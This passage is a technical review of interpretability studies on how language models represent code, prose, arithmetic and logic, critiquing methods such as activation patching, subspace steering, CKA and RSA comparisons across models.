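
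The selected neurons were mostly in the first five layers, with a smaller cluster around layers 18 to 22. Neurons specific to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers, where the model has to produce the right syntax. This fits the logit-lens results, in which the program's own tokens become dominant near the final layer.

### The same arithmetic neurons in symbols, stories and Python

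Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, chose neurons by their effect on the answer rather than by how often they were active. They wrote each calculation as symbols, as a word problem and as Python, and gave it to three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The largest model got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 65% in word problems and 97% in Python.

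For each format, the researchers found the neurons whose activations mattered most to correct answers, looking only at the last token and, in the largest model, only from layer 16 on. The three sets overlapped most when the researchers kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Disabling the neurons shared by all three sets quickly damaged the model's arithmetic, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. When the researchers kept only the shared neurons in these layers and replaced the other neurons' activations with averages, the model still added and subtracted almost as well as before.

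Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model solved in Python but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the Python run into the symbolic one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in both formats but sometimes fails to activate it properly.

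The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A linear probe could already read the answer from the largest model's activations at layer 19, so some of the copied activations probably contained the answer itself. Copying a correct answer into a failed run would fix that run even if the two formats used different methods of calculation. The functions that the researchers assigned to the neurons also suggest that the copied activations carried information about the answer. For addition in symbols, about four-fifths of the labels described a property of the result, such as its last digit or its range, and most of the others described the numbers being added.

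The shared neurons may therefore contribute more to writing out the answer than to calculating it. Code and prose would still overlap, since the same neurons contribute to the answer in both. But the interventions left attention and the earlier layers intact, and those may handle Python and word problems differently. It's also unclear how many of the neurons are involved in calculation and how many just process numbers. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) includes a task that could help distinguish them, in which a model rewrites 2\*1+3 as "two times one plus three" without calculating it.

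### How close each programming language lies to English

Even if code and prose are far apart in activation space, some programming languages may be closer to prose than others. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) measured this in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, using solutions in 11 programming languages to contest problems and the problems' English descriptions. They studied three models trained on code: StarEncoder, CodeLlama 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

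Diera and colleagues first had to correct for two distortions. One was that activations in these models share a large common component, which makes unrelated texts look alike. For example, the vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) point in opposite directions and have a cosine similarity of −1, but adding (10, 0) to both raises it to 0.98. In CodeLlama, the average similarity between two random programs was at least 0.74 in every layer. They removed the common component by subtracting the average activation.

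The other distortion was program length. Python solutions averaged about 280 characters and Rust solutions about 1,700. In one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, the ranking of languages by closeness to English had a correlation of 0.96 with their average length. The researchers therefore kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters.

After both corrections, Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English in all three models, and Java, C, C++ and Go were farthest. The researchers paired each program with random problem descriptions, so these distances are between kinds of text and don't show whether a program is close to its own description.

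Shared vocabulary is not the main reason for the ranking. Java had the most tokens in common with the English descriptions but was among the farthest from English in the models' activations. Removing common English words and programming keywords didn't change this mismatch. Other surface features might still explain the ranking. For example, short programs in Java, C, C++ and Go usually begin with imports or declarations that a Ruby or Python program can leave out.

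These results also cast doubt on the idea that one programming language serves as a hub for the others. Kargaran and colleagues had measured how often a piece of code was closer to its translation than to any other piece, and found that C# matched the other languages best. Diera and colleagues tested each language as a hub by rotating the activations for two other languages into its space and trying to match solutions to the same problem. PHP, C++, JavaScript, Ruby and Java were nearly tied, and C# came ninth out of 11.

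Ruby's space worked best for matching English descriptions to code, and Python's came second, but the matches were still poor. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct program among 100 candidates. Ruby's space scored 0.14, while random guessing would score about 0.05. Wu and colleagues also had difficulty finding similar activations for functions and their descriptions.

### One kind of structure in code, logic and language

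Logit-lens and distance measurements don't show how a model keeps track of the parts of a program. `f(x, y)` and `f(y, x)` contain the same tokens but can give different results, so a model has to represent which token is in which place. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether one kind of equation could describe these representations in arithmetic, logic, code and language. They used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that is larger than most models in this research.

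The equation describes an activation as a set of pairs. Each pair consists of a filler, such as the letter Q, and a role, such as "second letter in list x". Both have a vector, and the equation combines them by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. For example, (2, 1) and (1, 3) give a table with rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). It then adds up the tables for all the pairs and applies a linear map:

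activation ≈ W(Σ filler ⊗ role) + b

McCoy and colleagues fitted the vectors, W and b to GPT-OSS's activations, then replaced the model's activations for the input with the equation's output in every layer. The model's scores on six tasks fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on average. In the coding task, the model had to work out what a short Python function would do to a list. The language tasks included turning active sentences into passive ones.

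They could also edit single pairs. When they changed the representation of which variable a function call used, in 96% of trials the model answered as if the program had used the new variable. Moving a letter from one list to another worked 95% of the time, and moving an adjective from a sentence's object to its subject worked 98% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90%. These edits are much more specific than ordinary steering, and their success would be hard to explain if the equation fitted the activations only by coincidence.

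GPT-OSS seems to attach items to positions in both code and prose, but the results don't show that it uses the same directions for both. The researchers fitted a separate equation for each task and layer, so the vectors for Python lists and for English sentences may have nothing in common. Roles designed for each task also worked better than general ones based on word order.

### The missing angle between code–prose and reasoning–recall

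No study appears to have fitted a direction between code and prose and measured its angle to a reasoning–recall direction. The closest work, *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026), describes directions between pairs of programming languages and between pairs of software libraries. When a prompt didn't specify a language or library, the three models studied usually chose common ones such as Python and NumPy. Adding a direction shifted them toward the alternative, sometimes almost completely, though the effect varied with the model and the target. This is evidence that a direction can influence which language or library a model uses, but it doesn't show whether a similar direction separates code from prose.

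The missing measurement would be simple. Let d be the average activation for code minus the average for prose, and let r̂ be the reasoning–recall direction at the same layer, rescaled to length one. The cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = (average score of code − average score of prose) / ‖d‖

where a text's score is its projection onto r̂. If code averages 2.4, prose averages 1.4 and d has length 10, the cosine is 0.1 and the angle is about 84 degrees. Hong and colleagues already plotted programming tasks alongside their reasoning and recall questions, but the angle also requires prose versions of the same tasks.

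A cosine of 0.1 would be well above chance, because random directions in models of this size are almost at right angles, but it wouldn't show that the model treats code as a kind of reasoning. Code often contains more numerals than prose, and so do the questions that Hong and colleagues labeled as reasoning. That alone could make the two directions more similar, unless the code and the prose contained the same numbers.

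## The same idea written as prose, mathematics and code

Yuan and Su built a set of matched texts from 18 concepts in arithmetic, logic, relations, causation and spatial reasoning. They made three examples of each concept in each of six forms (English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of premises), for a total of 324 texts. They gave these to five base models: GPT-2 XL, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

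One of the concepts is modus ponens, the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" together imply "Q". The English version argues from rain to wet ground. The mathematical version is P → Q, P ⊢ Q, and this is the Python version:

`def modus_ponens(p, q): return q if p else None`

The three versions express the same rule, but only the English one mentions rain, and the Python function's name reveals the concept. If other functions have similarly revealing names, a model could match code to its concept from the name.

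### Form outweighs content

Yuan and Su used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the distances between activations with the distances expected if activations were organized by form or by concept. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.53 for form and 0.10 to 0.20 for concept.

These scores exaggerate the difference because their maximums differ. When a theoretical list contains only zeros and ones, its rank correlation with the model's distances is

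ρ = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2A − 1)

where p is the share of pairs that match and A is the probability that a matching pair is closer together than a non-matching one. Only 5.3% of the pairs share a concept, so the highest possible score for concept is about 0.39. For form, p is 16.4% and the maximum is 0.64. Solving for A gives 84–91% for form and 63–76% for concept. Form still dominates, but by less than the raw correlations suggest.

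A linear probe can still recover the concept. Yuan and Su trained probes on texts in one form and tested them on texts in another. The probes identified the right concept 33% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This is good evidence that something about each concept carries over between forms, though it could partly be vocabulary. For example, the English text for greatest common divisors contains "gcd" and two numbers, which may well reappear in the Python version. A classifier given only the tokens would show how much of the accuracy such overlaps explain.

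### How averaging isolates a content subspace

The toy model from earlier shows how Yuan and Su separated content from form. It represents "reverse a list" as (5, 2, 1) in code and (−5, 2, 1) in prose, and "add up a list" as (5, −1, 2) in code and (−5, −1, 2) in prose. Averaging each idea over its two forms gives (0, 2, 1) and (0, −1, 2). The first number, which depends only on form, cancels out. The two averages differ along only one direction, (0, 3, −1), so PCA finds that direction, and the code and prose versions of each idea have the same projection onto it.

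Yuan and Su computed an average for each of 18 concepts at each layer, using 18 texts per concept. After centering, these 18 averages span at most 17 dimensions, just as three points always lie in a plane. Yuan and Su kept the ten directions with the most variance, which accounted for 85–87% of the variance between the averages.

| Texts that match in | Activations used | RSA score | Chance that a matching pair is closer |
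|---|---|---|---|
| Form | All dimensions | 0.43–0.53 | 84–91% |
| Concept | All dimensions | 0.10–0.20 | 63–76% |
| Form | Ten-dimensional subspace | 0.01–0.12 | 51–59% |
| Concept | Ten-dimensional subspace | 0.32–0.37 | 91–98% |

The subspace holds almost no information about form, and its concept score is close to the maximum. When the researchers instead averaged the texts in each form, they got a five-dimensional subspace with a form score of about 0.63 and a concept score of about zero.

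The concept score is less impressive than it looks because Yuan and Su fitted the subspace to the same texts and labels they scored it on. Each text pulls its concept's average toward itself, so it tends to project near that average even if it has little in common with the concept's other texts. This effect can be strong in a space with thousands of dimensions. Probe accuracy also rose by 8 to 20 points in the subspace, but Yuan and Su had used the labels of the texts in the test form to compute the averages.

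The researchers therefore fitted the subspace without three, six or nine of the concepts and tested it on those they had left out. The RSA scores for three models were between 0.28 and 0.42. These are about as high as the original scores, but the maximum possible score is higher when fewer concepts are tested (0.81 for three and 0.53 for nine). The chance that a matching pair was closer than a non-matching one was 74–81%, compared with 91–98% for the fitted concepts. The subspace seems to capture content that extends to new concepts, though less completely than the original scores suggest.

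Probes on the held-out concepts were right 29–45% of the time. Yuan and Su compare this with 5.6% for guessing, which is correct only if the probes chose among all 18 concepts. If they chose among only the three held-out ones, guessing would be right 33% of the time, and even the probes' highest score, 45%, would be a weak result.

### Patching English into mathematics, Chinese and Python

Yuan and Su next tested whether activations are interchangeable between forms. They replaced the activation for a text with the activation for the same concept in another form, let the model continue, and counted how many of its ten most likely next tokens stayed the same.

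| Source → target | Top-ten tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English → mathematics | 65–73% |
| English → Chinese | 27–50% |
| English → Python | 16–22% |

They attribute the gap between mathematics and Python to the difference between declarative forms, which state what is true, and procedural forms, which describe steps to carry out. They suggest that safety measures developed on English text may transfer well to mathematics but poorly to code.

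The result for Chinese doesn't fit this explanation well. An English sentence and its Chinese translation are both declarative, yet patching between them keeps far fewer tokens than patching between English and mathematics. The score could be low because a model that has just read Chinese will usually continue in Chinese, so the next tokens differ in language. But if the choice of words in the continuation matters that much for Chinese, it could also affect the result for Python.

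The texts may also differ in how close they are to English. Yuan and Su's list of concepts gives A ∩ B as its English example for set intersection and f(g(x)) for function composition. These may just be abbreviations, but if the actual English texts contain as much notation, the English and mathematics would look similar even before the model processed their meaning.

Another possible cause is how each text ends. In the modus ponens example, the English ends with a period, the mathematics with the letter Q and the Python with `None`. The model uses the activation at the last token to predict what comes next, and *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that training doesn't teach it to summarize a sentence there. But a period can hold a lot of information. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), GPT-2 could still answer questions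 when the researchers zeroed almost everything in its later layers except the activations at periods and question marks. DeepSeek and Gemma models showed a different pattern, so whether a period summarizes the text may depend on the model.

Endings alone don't explain why mathematics does so much better than Python, because both end differently from the English. Researchers could remove this difference by giving every text the same ending. PromptEOL, a method for turning sentences into vectors, does something similar by putting each sentence in a template that prompts the model to give the sentence's meaning in one word. The researcher then reads the activation at the end of the template.

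A direct test of the declarative–procedural explanation would vary whether a text is declarative or procedural separately from whether it is English or code. Prolog can state a rule declaratively, as in `wet :- rain.`, while English can give a procedure, such as "Check whether it is raining. If it is, conclude that the ground is wet." If Yuan and Su are right, ordinary English should be more compatible with Prolog than with Python, and the English procedure should be closer to Python than the English statement is. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of code models, does not settle this question either, because both of its programming languages are imperative (written as instructions). Yuan and Su's Python example is a weak test because it returns a single expression and has hardly any steps.

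### Why a high overlap need not mean transfer

For their main causal claim, Yuan and Su replaced only the part of an activation inside the ten-dimensional subspace and compared the result with other replacements.

| Part replaced | Top-ten tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Ten random dimensions | About 99% |
| Ten-dimensional content subspace | 90–96% |
| Ten dimensions with the most variance | 60–74% |
| Whole activation | 44–56% |

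The paper concludes that the subspace is causally sufficient for reasoning across forms. But the measure gives high scores to replacements that change nothing, which is why random dimensions score highest. In the toy model, replacing the last two numbers of (5, 2, 1) with those of (−5, 2, 1) changes nothing, so the overlap would be 100% even if the model never used those numbers.

The way the subspace is built makes this outcome likely. Averaging over forms selects directions in which the versions of a concept are similar, so swapping those directions makes only a small change. The directions with the most variance mostly reflect form, and swapping them makes a larger change. The ranking in the table could come from this difference in size alone. Comparing the content subspace with random changes of the same size would help show whether it does.

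Yuan and Su reply that the swap is meaningful because removing the subspace affects the output. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.05 to 0.43 for the content subspace and 0.70 to 2.02 for the form subspace, even though the form subspace has half as many dimensions. In every model except GPT-2 XL, removing form had at least 14 times as much effect as removing content. The ablation set the projections to zero without centering them first, which may account for some of the effect. This is some evidence that the model uses these directions, but it doesn't show that swapping them transfers an idea.

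The published figures are also inconsistent. In all five models, the reported overlap for the content subspace is above its 95% confidence interval. For GPT-2 XL, the overlap is 90.4% and the interval is 82% to 89%. Yuan and Su calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the concepts, which should normally give a range around the reported value, so the values and intervals may come from different data or calculations. Mistral's overall scores of 95.5% for the subspace and 55.7% for the whole activation also appear in the appendix as averages for English into mathematics alone. If the main table covers only that pair, it includes no results for code.

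### Patching in a different idea

Swapping in a different concept would be more informative. In the toy model, we could take the activation for code that reverses a list, (5, 2, 1), and replace its content numbers with those from prose about summing a list. The result, (5, −1, 2), is the activation for code that sums a list. If the model, given [1, 2, 3], then predicted 6 instead of [3, 2, 1], we would see that the content had moved from prose to code.

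Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on human languages in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They had Llama 2 7B translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. At the last token of the French word, from a chosen layer onward, they inserted the average activations for "book" taken from prompts in other language pairs. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model favored the Chinese word for "book". Because the inserted activations came from other languages, a representation tied to one language would be unlikely to produce this result. They found similar results in six more models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

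Naganna and colleagues came close to running this test on code. When they copied neuron activations from Python into symbolic arithmetic, they defined a "mismatched" condition in which the activations came from a calculation with different numbers. If the model had then given the answer to that other calculation, this would have shown what information the activations carried. But they discuss results only for matching calculations and random neurons.

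Even when the output changes as predicted, researchers need to read what the model wrote. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to the multilingual model EuroLLM and checked its translations by hand. Without patching, the model sometimes copied a French word into English unchanged, such as "coin", which means "corner". Patching made the model translate such words or choose another sense of an ambiguous one. This accounted for some of the apparent improvement, so the patched model wasn't necessarily better at translation.

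*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how swapping a subspace can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace to distinguish the ideas being tested. Suppose that each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for one idea and −1 for another, but the model ignores it. The second is always 0 for real text, but changing it would change the output. Replacing the component of (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of (1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, which no real text produces, so the output changes. The direction would seem to carry the idea, although the model normally uses neither number to distinguish the two ideas. The same can happen with ten dimensions, so after a successful swap, researchers need to check that the resulting activations resemble real ones.

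A representation can also be the same across formats without being the main cause of the model's answers. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, such as antonyms and translation, using prompts in English, prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice prompts. They ranked the attention heads in two Llama and two Qwen models by how consistently each head represented a relation across formats, then ranked them again by how much patching each head affected the answer. In each model, at most four heads were in the top 20 of both rankings.

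They also steered models with the summed activations of these heads. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B was given antonyms mixed with French translations and had to complete "salty". They steered it with activations from multiple-choice prompts. Activations from the causally important heads mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, while those from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points. The shared representation can therefore influence the output, but the heads the model relies on most in each format appear to mix the relation with the format. Yuan and Su's subspace could likewise hold real content that the model uses little when it reads or writes code.

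### Do the five models share the subspace?

Yuan and Su also compared their models' content subspaces, which they call universal. They projected all 324 texts onto each model's ten-dimensional subspace and applied CCA. The average correlation was 0.92 for the two Qwen models and 0.79 to 0.90 for models from different families.

These scores should be compared with a baseline above zero. The 18 averages vary in at most 17 dimensions, and any two ten-dimensional subspaces of a 17-dimensional space must overlap in at least three dimensions, just as two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space must share a line. If the texts clustered tightly around their concepts' averages, at least three of the ten correlations would be 1 even if the models arranged the concepts in unrelated ways, and the average of all ten would be about 0.7 for random arrangements. Real clusters are looser, which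 lowers the baseline, but a score of 0.79 is still less remarkable than it would be against a baseline of zero. Shuffling the concept labels in one model before comparing the averages would give the right baseline.

Yuan and Su's other measure avoids this problem. For each pair of models, they compared the distances between the 18 concept averages in one model with the same distances in the other. The correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.93, where unrelated arrangements would give about zero, so the models seem to arrange these concepts similarly.

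But the models could agree because their inputs contain the same words. Arithmetic texts contain numerals, set-theory texts share symbols, and spatial texts repeat words such as "north" and "inside", so a table of word counts might arrange the concepts in much the same way. Yuan and Su don't compare the models with such a table, so we can't tell how much of the agreement is due to vocabulary. *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* gives another reason for caution. It found that the directions used to read out answers in 50 models depended more on the benchmark than on the model.

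### A subspace shared by English and symbolic proofs

Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, looked for content shared by English proofs and formal logic, and tested whether that content could improve a model's reasoning. For PrOntoQA, a benchmark about invented categories, they used 1,000 pairs of proofs. A typical pair expresses "All flurps are red" in words and as a formula.

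They averaged each proof's activations over its tokens, reduced the dimensions with PCA, and used CCA to find the 32 directions in the English activations that correlated best with directions in the symbolic ones. While the model wrote out its reasoning, they strengthened the part of each activation that lay in this subspace:

h′ = h + λ‖h‖ × Ph / ‖Ph‖

Here Ph is the projection of h onto the subspace and λ sets the strength. The added vector always has length λ‖h‖, however small the projection is.

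Steering raised accuracy in all 20 combinations of five models and four sets of test questions, by 1.6 to 11 percentage points over unsteered step-by-step reasoning. The researchers chose the steering layer and strength using questions outside the test sets, which makes the gains more credible. But giving the model three worked examples without steering did better than steering in 11 of the 20 cases and equally well in one.

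Fang and colleagues also compared their subspace with random directions, using Llama 3.1 8B on PrOntoQA. Steering along random directions did not consistently improve accuracy at any strength, so the gain on PrOntoQA depends on the direction. Steering with the subspace fitted to PrOntoQA also improved accuracy by 2.6 to 4.4 points on the logic problems in LogiQA 2.0 and by 3.2 points on another reading test, but barely changed accuracy on a test of common sense.

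It is less clear what the subspace represents. Tokens for individuals and categories had the largest share of their activations in it, while negations and words such as "every" had less. This would be expected if CCA had partly matched names. "Mip is a flurp" and `flurp(Mip)` share both of their content words, and in the published examples both versions of a proof also end with the same sentence giving the answer. A further test could replace the names in the symbolic proofs with unrelated ones and remove the final sentence. If the subspace still improved reasoning, shared logical structure would be a more convincing explanation.

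The English and symbolic activations correlated strongly in the early layers, less in the middle, and strongly again near the end, but Yuan and Su found their shared subspace in the middle layers. The studies used different texts and measures, but the strong early correlation may partly reflect names that appear in both versions. Shared names would be easiest to detect in early layers, before the model has combined them with much of the surrounding text.

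Steering might also raise accuracy by helping the model finish its answer. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model had not reached it within 1,024 tokens. In one example, unsteered Llama kept repeating that it couldn't conclude anything, whereas the steered model stopped after a short argument. On PrOntoQA problems that Llama originally got wrong, steering shortened the reasoning by almost ten steps on average. Reporting how many unsteered answers hit the token limit or got stuck in loops would show how much of the gain came from better logic. The gain also depends on the number of dimensions. Accuracy on PrOntoQA was 70.6% without steering and 75.4% with 32 dimensions, but only 71.0% with 64 dimensions at the same layer and strength.

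### Keeping only the logic subspace

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, used a more demanding test. They asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B whether short arguments were valid, with answers of 1 or 2. For a given layer, they searched for a small subspace that was enough to preserve the model's answers when everything outside it was replaced with an average over neutral text:

h′ = μ + P(h − μ)

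Here μ is the average activation. They then did the opposite, replacing only the part inside the subspace. Two dimensions were enough in layer 22 of Qwen, and one was enough in layer 21 of Gemma.

| Intervention | Judging arguments | Facts, word memory and multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the subspace | 96–99% correct | At or below chance |
| Remove only the subspace | 50–51% correct (chance) | Almost unchanged |

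The accuracy figures are averages over the two models. The results also held for arguments with made-up words and for types of phrasing the researchers had left out of the search. The results separate logic from factual recall much more clearly than Fartale and colleagues did by disabling layers, heads and neurons. They also separate logic from arithmetic, as Merullo and colleagues' edits to model weights did.

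The logic subspace may represent the verdict more than the reasoning that produced it. A yes-or-no verdict needs only one dimension, and these layers are close to where a linear probe could first read an argument's validity reliably. Removing the subspace barely affected accuracy on factual questions with the same answer labels, so it isn't simply a signal to write "1" or "2". In Qwen's last tested layer, though, removing it reduced accuracy on those questions to zero but had no effect when the answers were labeled A and B, so the subspace evidently did control which digit the model wrote in that layer.

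Kean and Boix-Adsera varied the wording of their arguments, from "If the cube is little, then it is yellow" to "Rule: if P then W", but wrote none in Python. To test whether code shares the subspace, a researcher could rewrite the arguments as short programs, apply the same intervention by keeping only the dimensions found with the English versions, and see whether the model still judged them correctly.

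## Comparisons between independently trained models

Yuan and Su found that five models arranged 18 concepts in similar ways, although shared vocabulary could explain part of the agreement. Other researchers have compared up to 50 models, and their results range from close agreement to almost none. To interpret these results, we need to know what score each measure would give two models with nothing in common.

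### What unrelated models would score

The most common measure is linear CKA, or ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where X and Y are the two models' tables of activations. Suppose that both tables contain only independent random numbers, with n rows (one per text) and d columns. The numerator is a sum of d² squares, one for each pair of columns. Chance correlations make each square about n, and squares can't cancel out, so the total is about nd². The denominator is about n²d + nd², which gives an expected score of about

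d / (n + d)

With 1,024 texts and 4,096 numbers per activation, pure noise would score about 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which usually lowers this baseline, so researchers have to measure it.

| Measure | Average score for unrelated activations |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | About d/(n + d) for random numbers |
| RSA (straight-line distances) | 0 |
| CCA | 1 if there are at least as many coordinates as texts |
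| Nearest-neighbor overlap | k/(n − 1) for k neighbors |

The last measure finds each text's k nearest neighbors in both models and calculates the fraction the two sets share. Changes that leave each text's neighbors the same don't affect the score. With ten neighbors and 1,024 texts, the score expected by chance is only about 0.01.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić measure the floor by shuffling. They pair each item in one model with a random item in the other, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

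(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if that is negative. A raw score of 0.85 with τ at 0.80 becomes 0.25. Researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers, which inflates the score further, since two 32-layer models offer 1,024 pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues therefore pick the best pair in every shuffle too.

Shuffling removes every connection between the two models, including their shared input, so researchers also need to compare networks with random weights to find out how much of a score comes from training. Usama and Chang (2026) made this comparison in *Convergence Without Understanding*, a study of 16 models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. CKA averaged 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones.

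This weakens their main argument. They found a CKA of 0.875 between models in the layers before a probe could predict whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. They conclude that models process inputs alike but reason differently. But untrained networks also score about 0.875, so the early similarity may have little to do with training. Different output vocabularies could partly explain the later drop.

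Usama and Chang also found higher CKA on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most models solved (0.830), though the pattern was reversed for mathematics. The two groups may contain different mixtures of benchmarks, which could affect the scores. CKA was 0.912 for the five problems that every model solved, but with only five texts and thousands of coordinates, even unrelated representations can score close to 1.

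### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which states that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. As part of their evidence, they compared language models' representations of 1,024 texts with image models' representations of the matching images. The more capable a language model was, the more its representations resembled those of the image models.

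Gröger and colleagues repeated this analysis with calibrated scores for 204 pairs of language and image models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between those items. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) also favors neighborhood measures, in a study of transformers trained on artificial languages that share high-level grammar but differ in lower-level rules.

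Even the neighborhood result depends on the number of items. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report that agreement between text and image models collapses on larger collections unless k grows in proportion, and that agreement stops rising among recent language models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. The ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but the closest 0.001% of a million, so agreeing on them is much harder in the larger collection. Both papers are compatible with models that share a coarse arrangement but differ in its details.

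*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared neighbor overlap, which is local and ignores exact distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on them. The paper builds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that two models share. This overlap also rose with model size, so the paper concludes that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods.

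But a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbor, so at least half of its links are local. It therefore isn't surprising that this measure and neighbor overlap ranked the 204 pairs almost identically (a correlation of 0.968). More usefully, they found that the increase with model size flattened out when they gave shared neighbors less credit if their distances differed between the two models. This agrees with Gröger and colleagues.

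Comparisons between language models alone give similar results. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on web text. RSA averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of texts, but only about 0.10 when they included only each text's closest neighbors (0.5% of the collection). This is compatible with the findings of Gröger and colleagues, who measured how agreement changes with capability, not whether it is higher locally or globally. Some of the drop is statistical, because distances within a small neighborhood vary little, so the same amount of noise lowers their correlation more.

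Wu and Khosla also gave one model altered sentences and the other the originals. Changes in logical scope, such as from "not every guest left" to "every guest stayed", reduced agreement between the models more than changes in syntax, in who did what to whom, or in the order of a discourse. The shared arrangement therefore seems to reflect more than the words in a sentence.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found less evidence of shared meaning. Three of its four models reliably grouped words for related topics, but only one did so for synonyms that look different. The paper suggests that models may agree mainly because they learned from similar statistics about which words occur together.

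### Which Python and Rust constructs get their own neurons

Most of these comparisons used ordinary sentences or images, so they provide little evidence about code. Wilam's *What, Where, and How* compares Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as `for` loops and imports. Testing both languages in both models can separate differences between the languages from differences between the models.

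For each construct, Wilam wrote sets of 50 prompts that contain it but vary in other ways. At every layer, he recorded the feed-forward part's output for the last token. He calls each number in this output a neuron, although the term usually refers to the longer list inside the feed-forward part. A neuron counts as active if its value is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Wilam kept only the neurons that were active for all the varied prompts, then removed any that were also active when the keyword appeared in a comment, string or variable name. Here is a made-up example:

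| Prompt | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| `for` loop over a list | 1, 2, 4, 7 |
| `for` loop over a dictionary | 1, 2, 5, 7 |
| `for` loop over a range | 1, 2, 7, 9 |
| "for" in comments and strings | 2, 3 |

Neurons 1, 2 and 7 are active for every loop, but neuron 2 also responds to the word "for" elsewhere, so only 1 and 7 count as neurons for the loop construct itself. The construct's "concept fraction" is the share of its neurons that remain after this exclusion, which here is 2/3.

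The constructs ranked similarly by concept fraction in the two models, with Spearman correlations of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. Wilam concludes that the task determines which constructs get dedicated neurons.

The Python figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 34 of the 58 constructs are built-in functions, which had low fractions in both models. If both models had ranked the other 24 constructs above all the built-ins and agreed on nothing else, the correlation would have been about 0.73. In Rust, the average fractions for the different kinds of construct were much closer together, so differences between kinds are less likely to explain the agreement. The models also received the same prompts, so a keyword might have a high fraction in both just because its prompts differ sharply from its comparison prompts.

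The models differed in where the fraction was highest:

| Language | Qwen (28 layers) | DeepSeek (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | About layer 19 | Layers 6–7 |
| Rust | About layer 17 | Layers 6–7 |

Wilam reports a gap of 12 to 13 layers in both languages. That matches the Python figures, but the Rust figures imply a gap of 10 or 11.

The fixed threshold of 0.5 could cause some of this gap, because typical activation sizes may differ between layers and models. For six Python keywords, including `import` and `break`, DeepSeek had almost no active neurons before layers 10 to 12. If other constructs follow this pattern, DeepSeek's peak at layers 6 and 7 is based on very few neurons, so one more or one fewer could change the fraction a lot. In Qwen's late layers, by contrast, nearly every neuron passed the threshold. Selecting the same percentage of neurons in every layer would show whether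 the gap is real.

Both models used some of the same neurons for equivalent constructs in Python and Rust. Across seven constructs, including loops and imports, the overlap averaged 39% in DeepSeek and 20% in Qwen. Function definitions overlapped least in both models, perhaps because Python's `def` and Rust's `fn` look different.

Wilam tested whether disabling the neurons affects predictions, but only in Qwen and only on Python. For four of seven constructs, disabling them clearly hurt predictions more than disabling random neurons did. The result was marginal for two others, and for `break` the random neurons had the larger effect. Because the test covered only Qwen, the differences between DeepSeek and Qwen have not been tested causally.

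Wilam interprets six measurements as evidence of two processing styles, one late and sharp (Qwen) and one early and smooth (DeepSeek). But with only two models, any set of differences can look like two styles. Wilam acknowledges this and proposes testing a third model. The comparison also can't show whether training data, architecture or random starting weights caused the differences. Comparing models that differ only in their random seed would help separate these causes.

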